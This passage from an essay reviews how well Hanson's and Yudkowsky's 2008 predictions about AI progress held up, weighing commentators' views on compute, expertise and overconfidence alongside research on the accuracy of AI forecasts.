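Another reader pointed out that the two clearest failures came from the same early period of Yudkowsky's life, so they couldn't show a pattern across his career. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was often overconfident but thought a mixed record was "the price of entry" for anyone breaking new ground. He said people should discount Yudkowsky's exact probabilities but still give his general view a lot of weight, since most of his critics had never risked a big prediction. Garfinkel replied that being original and being well calibrated are different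 skills, and that it matters whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 99%.

The writer Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, was amazed that anyone thought deep learning had vindicated Hanson. Gwern said that extremely simple programs had taken over whole fields, become more general and started to act more like agents, much as Yudkowsky had expected. He also argued that many researchers who now disagreed with Yudkowsky would not be working on AI safety without him.

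Gwern's summary also included vastly more compute, which Yudkowsky had said AI would not need. Garfinkel accepted that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and too fond of specialized modules, but thought Hanson's emphasis on compute and data was closer to the truth. He answered the point about influence with the example of someone who gives a 50% chance of nuclear war within five years, before events persuade others to raise their much lower estimates somewhat. That person noticed something important but may still have been overconfident.

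Garfinkel later wrote that he should have explained how he chose his examples, and that they didn't fully support his advice about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. He still thought Yudkowsky was biased toward dramatic predictions. The debate partly supports this, but Hanson's praise for Cyc and his estimate that human-level AI would take centuries show that less dramatic forecasts could also be badly wrong.

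### Theory, expertise and past forecasts

1a3orn took the results as support for Hanson's advice to rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions, because it is too easy to invent a theory that fits the past. Hanson's expectations about standard designs and shared improvements came from economics, and they mostly held up until at least 2023. Yudkowsky's view of compute, which he based partly on the evolution of human and chimpanzee brains, turned out to be wrong.

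This is good evidence for Hanson's rule, but he still made other mistakes while following it. He expected a wait of centuries, based on past rates of progress. The record of AI up to 2017 didn't include anything like a language model, and extrapolating from it worked only as long as the methods stayed similar.

In a wider study of AI forecasts, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five famous cases and found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than unaided expert judgment. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference knew as much about AI as anyone, yet thought ten people could make significant progress on some of its central problems in one summer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, saw the limits of the next decade's programs more clearly than many of the people who built them.

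Armstrong and Sotala had earlier compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the dates fell roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. One likely reason is a lack of feedback, since someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a model, so advice to prefer models could not have settled their argument in 2008. It would have helped more if they had given probabilities for what their models implied about the next ten years, such as how much compute the best systems would use or whether projects would share a common design. Muehlhauser complained that almost nobody in the surveys explained their reasoning. Hanson and Yudkowsky explained theirs at great length, but their readers still disagree about what some of their predictions were.
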